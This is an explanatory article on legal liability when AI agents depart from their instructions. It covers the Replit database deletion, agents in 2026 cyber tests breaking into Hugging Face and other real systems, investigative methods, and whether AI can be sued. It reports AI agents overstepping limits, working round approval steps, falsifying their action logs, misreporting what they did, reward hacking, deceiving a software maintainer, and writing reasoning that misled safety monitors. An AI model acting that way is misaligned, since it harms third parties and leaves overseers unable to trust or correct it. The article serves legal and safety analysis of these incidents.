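# Liability when an AI system acts against its programming or instructions, and whether the system itself can be responsible

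## What does it mean for an AI system to act against its programming or instructions?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools, with little human direction between steps. It may search the web, write and run code, change a database or pay for goods. Agents sometimes do things their makers did not design them to do, or things the people running them told them not to do. When someone suffers a loss as a result, a court may have to decide who is liable, and philosophers have asked whether the system itself could ever deserve blame. Both questions require first defining "against its programming" and "against its instructions", because the two phrases cover several different kinds of events.

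In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He was trying out "vibe coding", in which the customer describes the software in ordinary language and the agent writes it. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it ran commands that wiped the live database. According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), the loss covered data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent generated messages that described "a catastrophic failure on my part" and referred to explicit orders not to proceed without human approval. It also told Lemkin that no rollback (a return to an earlier saved copy) could bring the data back, but the rollback worked.

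Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". NDTV quotes him promising a refund and a postmortem. Replit began to separate customers' test databases from their live ones automatically, and Masad announced better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but cannot change the code. In its August 1 change log, Replit (2025) listed a new display that makes the two kinds of database easier to tell apart, and agent access to Replit's documentation.

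Most public knowledge of the agent's conduct comes from Lemkin's posts and from screenshots of the agent's messages. Even the best-known detail, the eleven warnings in capital letters, is uncertain. In SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the warnings concern the freeze. In the news report that appears as AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin mentions them after a different complaint, that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

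The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude models, according to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*. Replit built the agent around those models and ran it, and Lemkin gave it work. The developer is the company that trains or builds the AI system. The operator is the person or company that puts the system to work and gives it standing instructions, and the user is the person who gives it a particular task. One company can be both developer and operator, as Replit was. Other supply chains can involve more parties. A working group convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) counted seven kinds of participant, including firms that supply the tools an agent uses and outsiders who are harmed, according to IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026). Anthropic uses "operators" in roughly the sense given here, while OpenAI uses "developer" for a customer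 who builds on its models.

### Training, specification, instructions

Older software does what a programmer wrote. If a payroll program pays someone twice, an engineer can look for the line that did it. A language model, the part of an agent that plans and chooses actions, is instead trained, and *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes the usual steps. First, the developer has the model predict the next word or fragment of a word in a huge amount of text, and adjusts the numbers inside the model (its parameters) until the predictions improve. At that stage the model imitates its sources, good and bad. The developer then trains it on prompts paired with preferred responses. Finally, a second program scores the model's outputs, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make poorly scored responses rarer.

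Each of these training steps makes some responses more likely and others less likely. None of them adds an explicit rule to the model, such as a line forbidding changes to a database during a freeze. Training can only make the model likely to comply when given such an order.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which is backed by the Ministry of Justice, defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous" in its July 2026 legal statement on AI harms. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, commenting on the draft, explains "autonomous" as producing outputs that nobody determined or programmed in advance. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the final statement lists three difficulties that follow from this autonomy: an unpredictable relationship between inputs and outputs, opaque reasoning, and limited user control over outputs. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee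 and Chang, 2026) contrasts such systems with those discussed in earlier legal scholarship on artificial agents, such as e-commerce websites that execute human instructions with little deviation. An agent that interprets a broad goal and devises its own plan may deviate a great deal.

IMDA's group points out that many agents combine a model, which decides what to do next, with ordinary code that controls which tools and files the model can reach. This code either allows an action or blocks it. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction to the model. According to SaaStr's account, Replit's architecture offered no way to enforce it.

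A model receives instructions at several levels. The highest is a specification, a document in which the developer sets out how the model should behave. The operator's standing instructions come next, followed by the user's task. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each policy and instruction has an authority level, and that the model should follow "the letter and spirit" of the higher one when two conflict. A few hard rules apply to everyone. The rest are defaults that operators and users can change, so a user who asks for a roast should generally get one despite a default policy against abuse.

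Such documents leave much open. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 states high-level values "without precisely dictating the proper course of action", as Lawfare puts it, and the choice of training data can also alter a model's outputs. Riedl and Desai argue that listing every constraint in a complex environment is impractical, and perhaps impossible. Human assistants also work from incomplete instructions. An assistant told to send a document by overnight mail, but not which carrier to use, picks a sensible one, and lawyers treat that choice as within the assistant's authority. An assistant who spends $150 when the employer set a limit of $100 has disobeyed. The same distinction applies to AI agents, but it can be much harder to tell whether an agent filled a gap in its instructions or broke them.

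### Three senses of "against"

An act can go against the code, against what the developer intended, or against what the operator said.

Strictly speaking, an AI system cannot act against its code, because it computes whatever its program, parameters and input produce. This is as true of a deletion nobody wanted as it is of a correct answer. When people say that an agent "broke its programming", they usually mean that it got around a check someone had put in the code. IMDA's group heard of a real case in which an agent had fixed a bug and was ready to release the fix, but the head of engineering, who had to approve it, was off work in another time zone. The agent found a workaround and released the fix anyway. The approval step failed to stop the release because the code as a whole permitted the workaround.

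A second standard is the developer's intention, as shown by the specification, the choice of training data and what the company tells its customers. A third is the operator's instructions, which are usually the easiest to prove because someone wrote them down. These include a user's instructions to the extent that the operator lets users give them. In Replit's case, the deletion went against the customer's instructions and, judging by Masad's reaction, the company's intention. The code allowed it, however, because it had given the agent access to the live database.

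The three yardsticks often give different answers. Suppose that an operator forbids an agent to make any payment above $1,000 without approval, and the agent settles a $5,000 bill in five equal instalments on the same afternoon. It has followed the wording of the rule but defeated its purpose. Computer scientists call a similar pattern in training reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what the score was meant to measure. Riedl and Desai imagine a milder case, in which a user sends an agent to buy groceries, including eggs, just after an outbreak of bird flu. The agent has to weigh the higher price against going without a staple food. If it pays whatever the shop charges, it has followed the shopping list but may have done something the user would not have wanted.

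An AI system can violate its maker's rules by obeying an instruction. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists "simply following user or developer instructions" as one way an assistant can do harm, for example by helping with a violent act. A model that refuses such a request disobeys its user but does what OpenAI intended.

In a hypothetical case from IMDA's group, a user, Alice, tells her personal assistant agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. She has also told it to ask before any high-impact action. Her card details are in a document stored with a cloud provider whose service is down, so the agent hacks the provider's servers to fetch it. In its written reasoning, the agent classes the hack as high-impact and notes that it should consult her, but it goes ahead because she is asleep and the class may fill up. The agent is acting to complete Alice's task, but it breaks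 her instruction to ask first and does something illegal, which its supplier's terms of use forbid.

From here on, a *departure from instructions* means an act that goes against the system's design or its operator's instructions and does not result from a coding error, a set-up error or an outsider's interference.

### What can lie behind such an act

Very different causes can produce the same visible result, such as a deleted database. The table lists the main possible causes and how an investigator might recognize each one.

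| Cause | Its mark | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coding or set-up error | Ordinary code or permissions allowed something they should have blocked, and correcting them prevents a repeat | Test work and live customer data share one database |
| Unclear or conflicting instructions | The act fits a reasonable reading of at least one instruction | "Buy eggs", with no price limit, during a shortage |
| Tendency acquired in training | The instructions were clear, the tools worked and no outsider took part, yet the model chose the forbidden course | An agent works round an approval step to finish its task |
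| Outside interference | A third party's text or data changed what the system did | Prompt injection: commands hidden in a web page that the agent reads and obeys as if its operator had given them |
| Misuse by the user | The system did what the user asked, and the user asked for something forbidden | A user has an agent run a disinformation campaign |

Distinguishing the causes matters because each points to a different person. IMDA's group drew up a working list of the errors each participant could make. The model's developer could use biased or incorrect training data, whoever configures the system could grant overly broad permissions, and the company that deploys it could use it for the wrong purpose or fail to monitor it. English lawyers make a related distinction. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the UK statement deals with misuse by a bad actor separately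 from an AI system's own autonomous acts.

Causes can also combine, as they did in Replit's case. SaaStr's own account calls the shared database "the biggest issue" and admits that nobody on Lemkin's side had realised that the preview and development databases were the same. The harm that day required both the shared database and the agent's breach of the freeze. With separate databases, the breach would have spoiled only some test data. A lawyer for Replit's customer and a lawyer for Anthropic could therefore each give a true account of the incident that left out the other's half. The agent's false statement about rollback may have come from a lack of information rather than deceit, since it had no access to the documents that described the feature.

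The tendency acquired in training is the cause that gives most trouble. Take the agent that released its bug fix without approval. One observer will say that it disobeyed. Another will say that the developer produced a model that puts finishing the job above asking permission, and that this is a flaw in the way it was made, like a weak brake in a car. Both descriptions fit the facts, and more facts about the act will not choose between them, because in a trained system the disposition to disobey is itself a product of the making. (An employee's disobedience has a history too, but nobody manufactured the employee, and the injured party can sue the employee.)

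Both descriptions have weaknesses. Calling the behaviour a flaw requires a standard that it falls short of. For ordinary code, the standard is roughly what the programmer meant it to do. For a trained model, according to IMDA's paper, a reviewer has to look beyond the correctness of the code to the quantity and quality of the training data, and no definitive number of examples makes a model "properly trained". The developer may even have trained the model hard against the behaviour that appeared. The word "disobedience" gives everyone an excuse, and Mukherjee and Chang warn that an AI system's autonomy becomes "a shield" for its user, deployer and developer. Some members of the Singapore group answered that the companies involved already know that agents behave unpredictably, and that they can be held responsible for choosing to give an agent more freedom.

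Describing an act as disobedience also suggests a mind behind it. Replit's agent wrote in one message that it had "panicked instead of thinking", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. But a language model generates such sentences in the same way as its other text, and according to IMDA's paper, a model's stated reasoning may not match the process that produced the action. The message is therefore weak evidence of panic, or of anything else about the cause. The choice of description still matters in practice, because people who see a flaw turn to the law on defective products, while people who see disobedience turn to the rules on employees, under which an employer can be liable for a worker's wrong without being at fault.

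### Liability, fault and cause

Civil liability is an obligation to remedy a loss or a wrong, usually by paying money, and the injured party brings the claim. Criminal liability is liability to punishment. The state prosecutes, and serious crimes usually require a mental element such as intention, knowledge or recklessness.

Negligence is the main basis for a civil claim when no contract settles the matter. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty to take care, fell below the standard a reasonable person would have met, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of loss. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water burst from a reservoir and flooded a neighbouring mine, and the courts held that someone who brings a dangerous thing onto land is liable for the damage if it escapes, however careful they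 were. Legislators have since applied strict liability to many defective products.

A legal person is a human being, or a body such as a company, that can legally hold rights, owe duties, and sue or be sued. In most countries only a legal person can be liable, as Solicitors Journal explains, and AI agents are not legal persons. A claim over an agent's act must therefore be brought against a human or company.

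Causing a harm, deserving blame for it and being legally liable for it are three different things. The commands that Replit's agent ran caused the deletion, since the data would not have been lost without them. But causing a harm is not enough to make the agent blameworthy, just as a storm that brings down a power line is not to blame for the damage. Replit's offer of a refund does not establish blame or liability either.

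Liability and blame do not always go together. In an example from the UK statement, a hospital trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool could be liable to a patient for a fault in the tool even though the trust took every reasonable step to keep patients safe. IMDA's group doubted that the company behind Alice's agent owed the hacked cloud provider a duty of care, because a duty that wide might be owed to the whole world. Without a duty, the company would not be liable in negligence even if it were to blame for being careless. The group also considered the possibility that everybody in the story had taken reasonable care and the hack happened anyway. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when someone seems to deserve blame for a harm like that and no human meets the conditions for it.

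## How can investigators tell a departure from an error or outside interference?

To distinguish a departure from instructions from a set-up error or outside interference, investigators need to know what instructions the system had, what it did at each step, and whether changing one condition would have changed what it did. The Replit deletion left little evidence beyond posts and screenshots. Three groups of incidents in the summer of 2026 left far better records, and the organisations involved published long accounts of them.

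All three happened during cybersecurity tests, in which a developer or outside tester asks a model to break into a practice target and bring back a piece of secret data called the flag. To see the most the model can do, the testers usually switch off the filters that stop ordinary customers from using it for hacking.

The largest incident involved OpenAI, which in July 2026 set tens of thousands of agents to work on a test called ExploitGym. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.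 The agents took roughly 17,600 actions in the attack. Accounts of how long it lasted differ, partly because the attack took under a day or about three days depending on which events mark its start and end. An agent found working Hugging Face credentials on July 10, the break-in itself began early on July 11, many of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on July 12, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

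On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's fuller assessment, published in September, covers four incidents. Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package on PyPI, a public source of Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security firm's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, downloaded its users' records and deleted an account. An unreleased research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also got into third parties' systems.

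The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident between July 25 and 28. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

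### Instructions and access

Investigators start with the exact text the model received and the access it had, because they can't otherwise tell what it departed from. ExploitGym's instructions come closest to a plain prohibition. They told each agent to use only one specified weakness in the target software and warned that any other approach would fail. METR checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that an agent thought the attack on Hugging Face was part of the task, and found none. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

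Some agents may have treated requests on the message board as instructions, which complicates even this case. Once agents reached the board, they received requests and assignments from other agents, and an OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases. METR could not follow this up because its agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about training.

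In Anthropic's tests, all four prompts falsely stated that Claude had no internet access. None of them said which systems were in scope or limited where Claude could look for the flag. "You have no internet access" describes the environment but doesn't prohibit anything. If a model finds a connection after reading that sentence, either the operator was mistaken or the connection is part of the exercise. Based on the operator's words alone, it would be hard to call going onto the internet disobedience.

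The incidents can count as departures only by the other standard, the developer's intention. Anthropic did not intend Claude to attack strangers, and it accepts in its assessment that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail".

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had not told them not to deceive people online, because it had not seemed clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. The institute's term for the 19 actions, "unsanctioned", is therefore accurate, since nobody had either permitted or expressly forbidden them.

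### Logs

An agent's transcript contains the commands it ran, the responses it got, and the text it generated between commands while working out what to do, which researchers call its chain of thought. METR worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. It tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that sent them, and estimated from this that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

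With a record like that, investigators can establish who did what and in which order, but the system under investigation may have altered it. In at least 96 of METR's transcripts, about 7%, agents had inserted false entries that showed one command when a different one had run. The false entries METR found were small, obvious trials, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

The length of the transcripts is also a problem. Many were millions of words or word fragments long, and METR's team had six days at OpenAI. The team used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The model made mistakes that the team did not catch for some time. In one case, it summarised an agent's malicious code submission, which had an innocent-looking description, without making clear that the submission was deceptive.

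A search of transcripts can miss incidents, so a clean result may mean little. Anthropic's July search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, staff gathering material for METR found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, containing a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter picked out, and found nothing else as serious.

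An organization may also keep logs without reading them. OpenAI did not know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). AISI learned of its incident when a general security monitor flagged unusual traffic, and it stopped the tests within about an hour.

### Faults in the set-up

All three inquiries found ordinary faults. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be broken in the way the instructions require, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. OpenAI also had a warning. On June 26 agents had gained administrator access to an internal software store and were leaving one another messages there, and on July 4 their traffic caused an outage. OpenAI paused some tests, replaced the store with a fresh copy and approved a restart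 on July 7.

Another fault made the attack pointless. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. They didn't submit flags this way because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks.

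In Anthropic's January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. The command to do so failed because of another set-up error. The model tried seven more times before the session ended, and in the meantime broke into a third party's machine. An investigator who read only the log of the break-in would miss the attempts to quit.

To tell whether such a fault rules out a departure from instructions, investigators can ask whether it accounts for the harmful choice as well as the opportunity. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. If so, the connection was a cause, as the shared database was a cause of Lemkin's loss. Both faults gave a system the opportunity to do harm, but something else has to explain why it did. If every fault that provided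 an opportunity ruled out a departure, hardly any act would count as one, because some permission always allowed it.

AISI could apply a version of that test. In a number of its runs, a faulty prompt implied that no solution existed within the intended limits, which may have pushed agents to go beyond them. But in some runs the agent behaved the same way even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation.

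Models can also exploit a fault without harming anyone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, describes a review of recent internal tests, which found that models had exploited several set-up errors. None of these errors led to a break-in outside the test environment.

### Planted text and stolen credentials

A command hidden in a web page can influence an agent only if the agent reads it, so it should appear in the transcript shortly before the agent's behavior changes. Investigators search the pages, files and messages the agent read, and check whether an outsider logged in with stolen credentials. If the transcript is complete, finding no planted text is good evidence that there was none. Tampered training data is harder to rule out, because its effects are spread through the model's parameters and may appear only when the input contains a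 particular trigger.

None of the published accounts attributes the summer's incidents to an outsider, but they show that outside interference is an awkward category when agents write to one another. METR had an AI system classify the apparent reasons why 100 agents joined the attack in its busiest hour, and 25 of them had an assignment from another agent or were following a division of labour. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, a Mythos 5 agent in one of AISI's runs deliberately exposed its login for GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that other agents taking the same test could use it. Later agents found and used the accounts.

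A message of this kind works much like a prompt injection, because text that didn't come from the operator changes what the receiving agent does. But the sender was another of the operator's agents, working on the same test, so it makes little sense to call the message outside interference.

Stolen credentials can similarly mislead investigators. In a conventional investigation, a login with someone else's password points to a human intruder, but in these incidents the agents had found and used the credentials themselves.

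### Replaying the episode

A model may respond differently each time it receives the same input, so one episode shows only one of the things it might have done. Researchers therefore replay the episode many times. They cut the transcript off just before the harmful act, change a single item, and let the model continue from there. They then compare the results with those from the unchanged transcript. Anthropic ran such replays for three of its incidents.

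| Model | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the malicious package | Nothing | About 45% went ahead |
| | Added signs that the internet was real | About 45% went ahead |
| | Added a flat statement that the host was live on the public internet | None went ahead by the original route; 22% looked for a simulated one |
| Mythos 5, near harmful acts | Added a reminder of the task's limits immediately before the next step | 90% stopped |
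| | Added the same reminder three turns earlier | 40% stopped |
| Opus 4.7, on finding the real company | Nothing | About 69% engaged with its site |
| | Added a record showing an established business | About 67% engaged |
| | Added a banner forbidding access | About 23% engaged, nearly all only to read |
| | Added an operator's note forbidding access | None engaged |

Opus 4.7 seems to have mistakenly believed it had permission. Its written reasoning had already recognised the site as real, so more proof of that made no difference, but a clear prohibition stopped it. That makes it a poor example of defiance, though it may still have been reckless. When researchers asked whether it had authority to test the site, it answered yes in 75% of samples, but when they asked who had granted the authority, it conceded every time that it had none.

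Mythos 5 is harder to classify because its behavior fits neither ignorance nor a settled refusal to obey. When replays included signs that the internet was real, the share in which its reasoning mentioned that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead hardly changed. The reminder about the task's limits worked well for one step, then became much less effective. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity influences it more than an instruction given a few turns earlier.

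The research model had originally stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but it stopped within ten turns in only 5.5% of replays from that point. When researchers rewrote the task to offer a way of quitting without penalty, the model quit in every replay within four turns of its original target going down. Some of what looks like determination may therefore come from having no way to quit, which is something the task's designer controls.

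Of Anthropic's replay results, Mythos 5's response to signs that the internet was real comes closest to defiance. The signs did not deter the model, even when its reasoning mentioned them. In answers to a follow-up question, it acknowledged a possible effect on real people or systems 17% of the time in replays with these signs and 10% of the time in unchanged replays, a small difference with overlapping margins of error.

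That result seems at odds with the flat statement about a live host, which stopped the same model from taking its original route. But the signs, unlike that statement, had left room for doubt. In one replay, the model's reasoning described what it had found as either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and it went on "regardless". Mythos 5 may hold back only when it is certain that a target is real, whereas a careful person would stop if they suspected it was.

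Replays also have general weaknesses. They keep the earlier part of the transcript, so a model that has already misbehaved may simply keep misbehaving. In Anthropic's longer replays, another Claude model simulated the responses from the outside world, and an AI grader judged the results. A replay shows what tends to change the model's conduct under those conditions, but not what happened inside the model during the original incident.

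In the Hugging Face attack, this evidence is missing for about 95% of the agents involved. They ran on an unreleased OpenAI model that METR could not question. OpenAI said that after the incident it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", and that its own researchers could not use the model either.

### Other models, other versions

Investigators have reason to suspect the test if several models do the same thing in it, and a model's training if that model does it far more than the others. AISI's 122 runs covered seven models. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five did not misbehave. The open internet connection made the misconduct possible for all seven, but most runs went as intended.

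Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents and found a similar spread. In a hacking exercise that could not be solved within its limits, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%, and Sonnet 5 in 12%. These percentages should be read with some caution because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Another flaw in the design is that models took the harmful actions in runs where their reasoning treated the surroundings, or the people in them, as fake, which they were in the simulation.

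Comparing versions of one model can lead investigators to the developer's own decisions. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One included exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task had a legitimate obstacle. The other left them out and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Staff found the second version more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers continued training a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 with more exercises of this type. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where higher is worse, the copy's median score was 2, compared with 4 for the released model.

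Anthropic still found no single root cause, but its experiment supports the point that developers partly create a system's disposition to disobey.

In a related experiment, none of eight released Claude models attacked a simulated version of Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks encouraging reward hacking did so in 38% of runs. This makes it plausible that reward hacking in training contributed to the real attack in OpenAI's incident, but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI's model had a different developer and different training.

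### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

The obvious way to learn why an agent did something is to read what it wrote at the time. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI at first said its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. METR read the agents' reasoning and found that more of them appeared to be mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. This was the main apparent motive for about 60%, while finding solutions was the main one for about 30%. Of the 100 agents METR classified, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' work. METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

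Some passages look like a confession. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task's scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A sentence like that is very useful to a lawyer trying to show knowledge, if it reports the real cause of the act.

Anthropic's experience suggests that taking a model's written reasoning at face value can mislead investigators. In July the company said that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, a claim based on repeated statements in Claude's reasoning. In September it withdrew the claim, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". Researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the reasoning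 it wrote during the incident, the model had clearly recognised the evidence as real in about 1% of cases.

The model's answers to questions were also inconsistent. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of replies to an ordinary question and in 27% when researchers described the reply as a private note that operators would not read. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. At 44 of the 234 steps where the model's reasoning described its surroundings as simulated, the translation indicated that they were real. The tools' output is sometimes made up, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence.

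An AI system's misleading reasoning can keep people and monitoring programs from catching its misconduct. In the PyPI incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's references to a simulation led the monitor to classify them as harmless. When researchers gave the monitor the instructions, actions and results without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

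The reasoning in AISI's case gives conflicting evidence. An agent wrote that "GitHub is genuinely real" and then, iTnews reports, treated the developers it found there as part of the test. According to the institute's technical paper, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

A model's failure to mention a habit is even worse evidence, because training can teach it to stop mentioning the habit without giving it up. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* at the forum LessWrong explained how this can happen. If a developer penalises shortcuts that appear in a model's written reasoning but still rewards finished tasks, the model scores best by taking the shortcut and hiding it. An investigator who did not know about the penalty might conclude that the model had become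 more honest.

OpenAI tries not to train on its models' reasoning, which makes the Hugging Face transcripts more valuable. METR also noticed that the agents worked to falsify the record of their actions but did not seem interested in altering their reasoning. Written reasoning is still worth reading, especially where the model noted limits that it then ignored. It should carry the most weight when replays and comparisons support the same conclusion.

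### How far anyone can prove defiance

Investigators can establish some parts of a charge of defiance as ordinary facts. They can show that an instruction existed, that it was in the model's input when the model acted, and that no planted text or broken control accounts for the choice. With replays, they can also estimate how often the model goes ahead when the prohibition is in its input. These methods cannot establish that the model decided to flout authority in the sense that a person does, so "defiance" is a fair name for the pattern but an unproved explanation of it.

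By that standard, the attack on Hugging Face was a departure from instructions, because the agents had a clear limit and acknowledged it in their reasoning. Opus 4.7's attack was mainly a mistake that a set-up error made possible. The Mythos 5 incidents fall between these two cases, and they breached the developer's intentions more clearly than any operator's stated instructions.

Investigators have better evidence of a departure when a model runs into a boundary and tries to cross it than when its prompt leaves the matter open. Anthropic tested for this by giving models simulated coding jobs that they could not finish without probing or breaking the limits of their closed test environment. Mythos 5 made a concrete attempt to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main cause of the differences between its models, but it has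 not confirmed this.

Anthropic says it notified everyone affected by its four incidents. The security firm whose database Mythos 5 entered may have had its own record of the login, but Anthropic held the transcript that explained it. Anthropic has since published the transcript, which is unusual. A victim can usually see from its own server logs what reached its systems, but the developer or operator holds the prompt, the reasoning, the training history and the model needed for a replay.

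OpenAI's inquiry shows how control over those records can limit an investigation. The company set the dates, agreed the seven questions that METR could answer, and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR was not allowed to investigate how the behaviour arose in training. It took no payment, but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI twice invited the team back and gave it more data when it pointed out gaps. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits that its judgement calls about wording took into account the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

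Another commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, and asked for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have. Anthropic's agreement with METR over its own incidents is broader. It runs for at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the incident dates and lets employees share confidential information. Both arrangements are voluntary, so the investigators can only request records. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack may reveal more, because a court can order a company to hand records over.

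## Can an AI system be sued or prosecuted today?

An AI system cannot be sued or prosecuted under English or American law because it is not a legal person. When California sued over the attack on Hugging Face, it sued OpenAI rather than the agents.

### What a defendant has to be

If Jason Lemkin had sued the Replit agent that wiped his database, a judge would have dismissed the claim because the agent is not a legal person. That holds whether "the agent" means the Claude model, the software Replit built around it, or the session in which the deletion happened.

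The later stages of a lawsuit would not work either. A claimant has to serve the papers on the defendant, which means delivering them in a way the law accepts as notice. People can be served at home and companies at their registered offices, but a message to an agent's email inbox would give legal notice, at most, to whoever runs the agent. The defendant then has to respond, often through a lawyer, and an agent cannot make a contract to hire one. A court can often give judgment by default when a defendant stays silent, but a judgment binds the parties to the case, and the claimant would be the only party.

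Even if a claimant could sue an AI agent and win, collecting the money would be a problem. A person or company with no money can still be sued, though the lawsuit may be pointless. An AI agent differs because it cannot own anything. It may control a payment card or a cryptocurrency wallet, but the money legally belongs to a person or a company. A court officer who seized it would be taking the property of someone the claimant had not sued.

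Animals are in much the same position. If a dog disobeys its training and its owner's shouted orders and bites a child, the child's family will sue the owner. A court may order the dog's destruction, but the dog is not a party to the case. Courts in medieval and early modern Europe did put pigs on trial for killing children, but the practice died out.

A company can be sued, even though it has no body and can act only through people and machines, because legislation makes it a legal person. In England, under the Companies Act 2006, a company becomes a "body corporate" when it is registered and can then own property and owe debts in its own name. Being able to act or cause harm is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for being a defendant.

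Criminal law has the same requirement. Many American federal offences apply to "whoever" does the forbidden act, and the Dictionary Act, which defines common words in federal statutes, extends "whoever" to individuals, companies and other associations. In Britain, the Interpretation Act 1978 extends "person" to bodies of people, whether or not they are incorporated. Neither definition mentions machines. The usual punishments would not work either, since an AI system has no body to imprison and no money of its own to pay a fine. Its owner can switch it off without a conviction, as OpenAI did with the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack.

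### The English legal statement

The fullest account of the English position is the *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published on July 7, 2026. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and one of England's most senior judges, chairs the taskforce. According to Fountain Court Chambers, the taskforce aims to clarify how English law applies to new technologies. Jacob Turner, a member of the chambers, was one of the statement's six authors. They consulted a group of academics and practitioners, and the taskforce held a public consultation on a draft in January and February.

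SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded unequivocally that AI has no legal personality and cannot owe duties or incur liability. The taskforce therefore considers that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system in the way an employer is for an employee.

The statement is "not legally binding" (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026), so a judge can disagree with it. But English courts have cited and followed the taskforce's earlier conclusions on cryptocurrency, and they are unlikely to depart from this statement because it restates an orthodox position and no statute contradicts it. It is less help on prosecutions because it deals with private law, and CMS's *UKJT consultation* notes that the draft expressly excluded criminal matters.

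### Three chatbots in court

The best-known decision involves Air Canada's chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight. The chatbot indicated that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada's staff later refused the reduction because the airline did not allow retroactive applications. Moffatt claimed C$880, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability*, and took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

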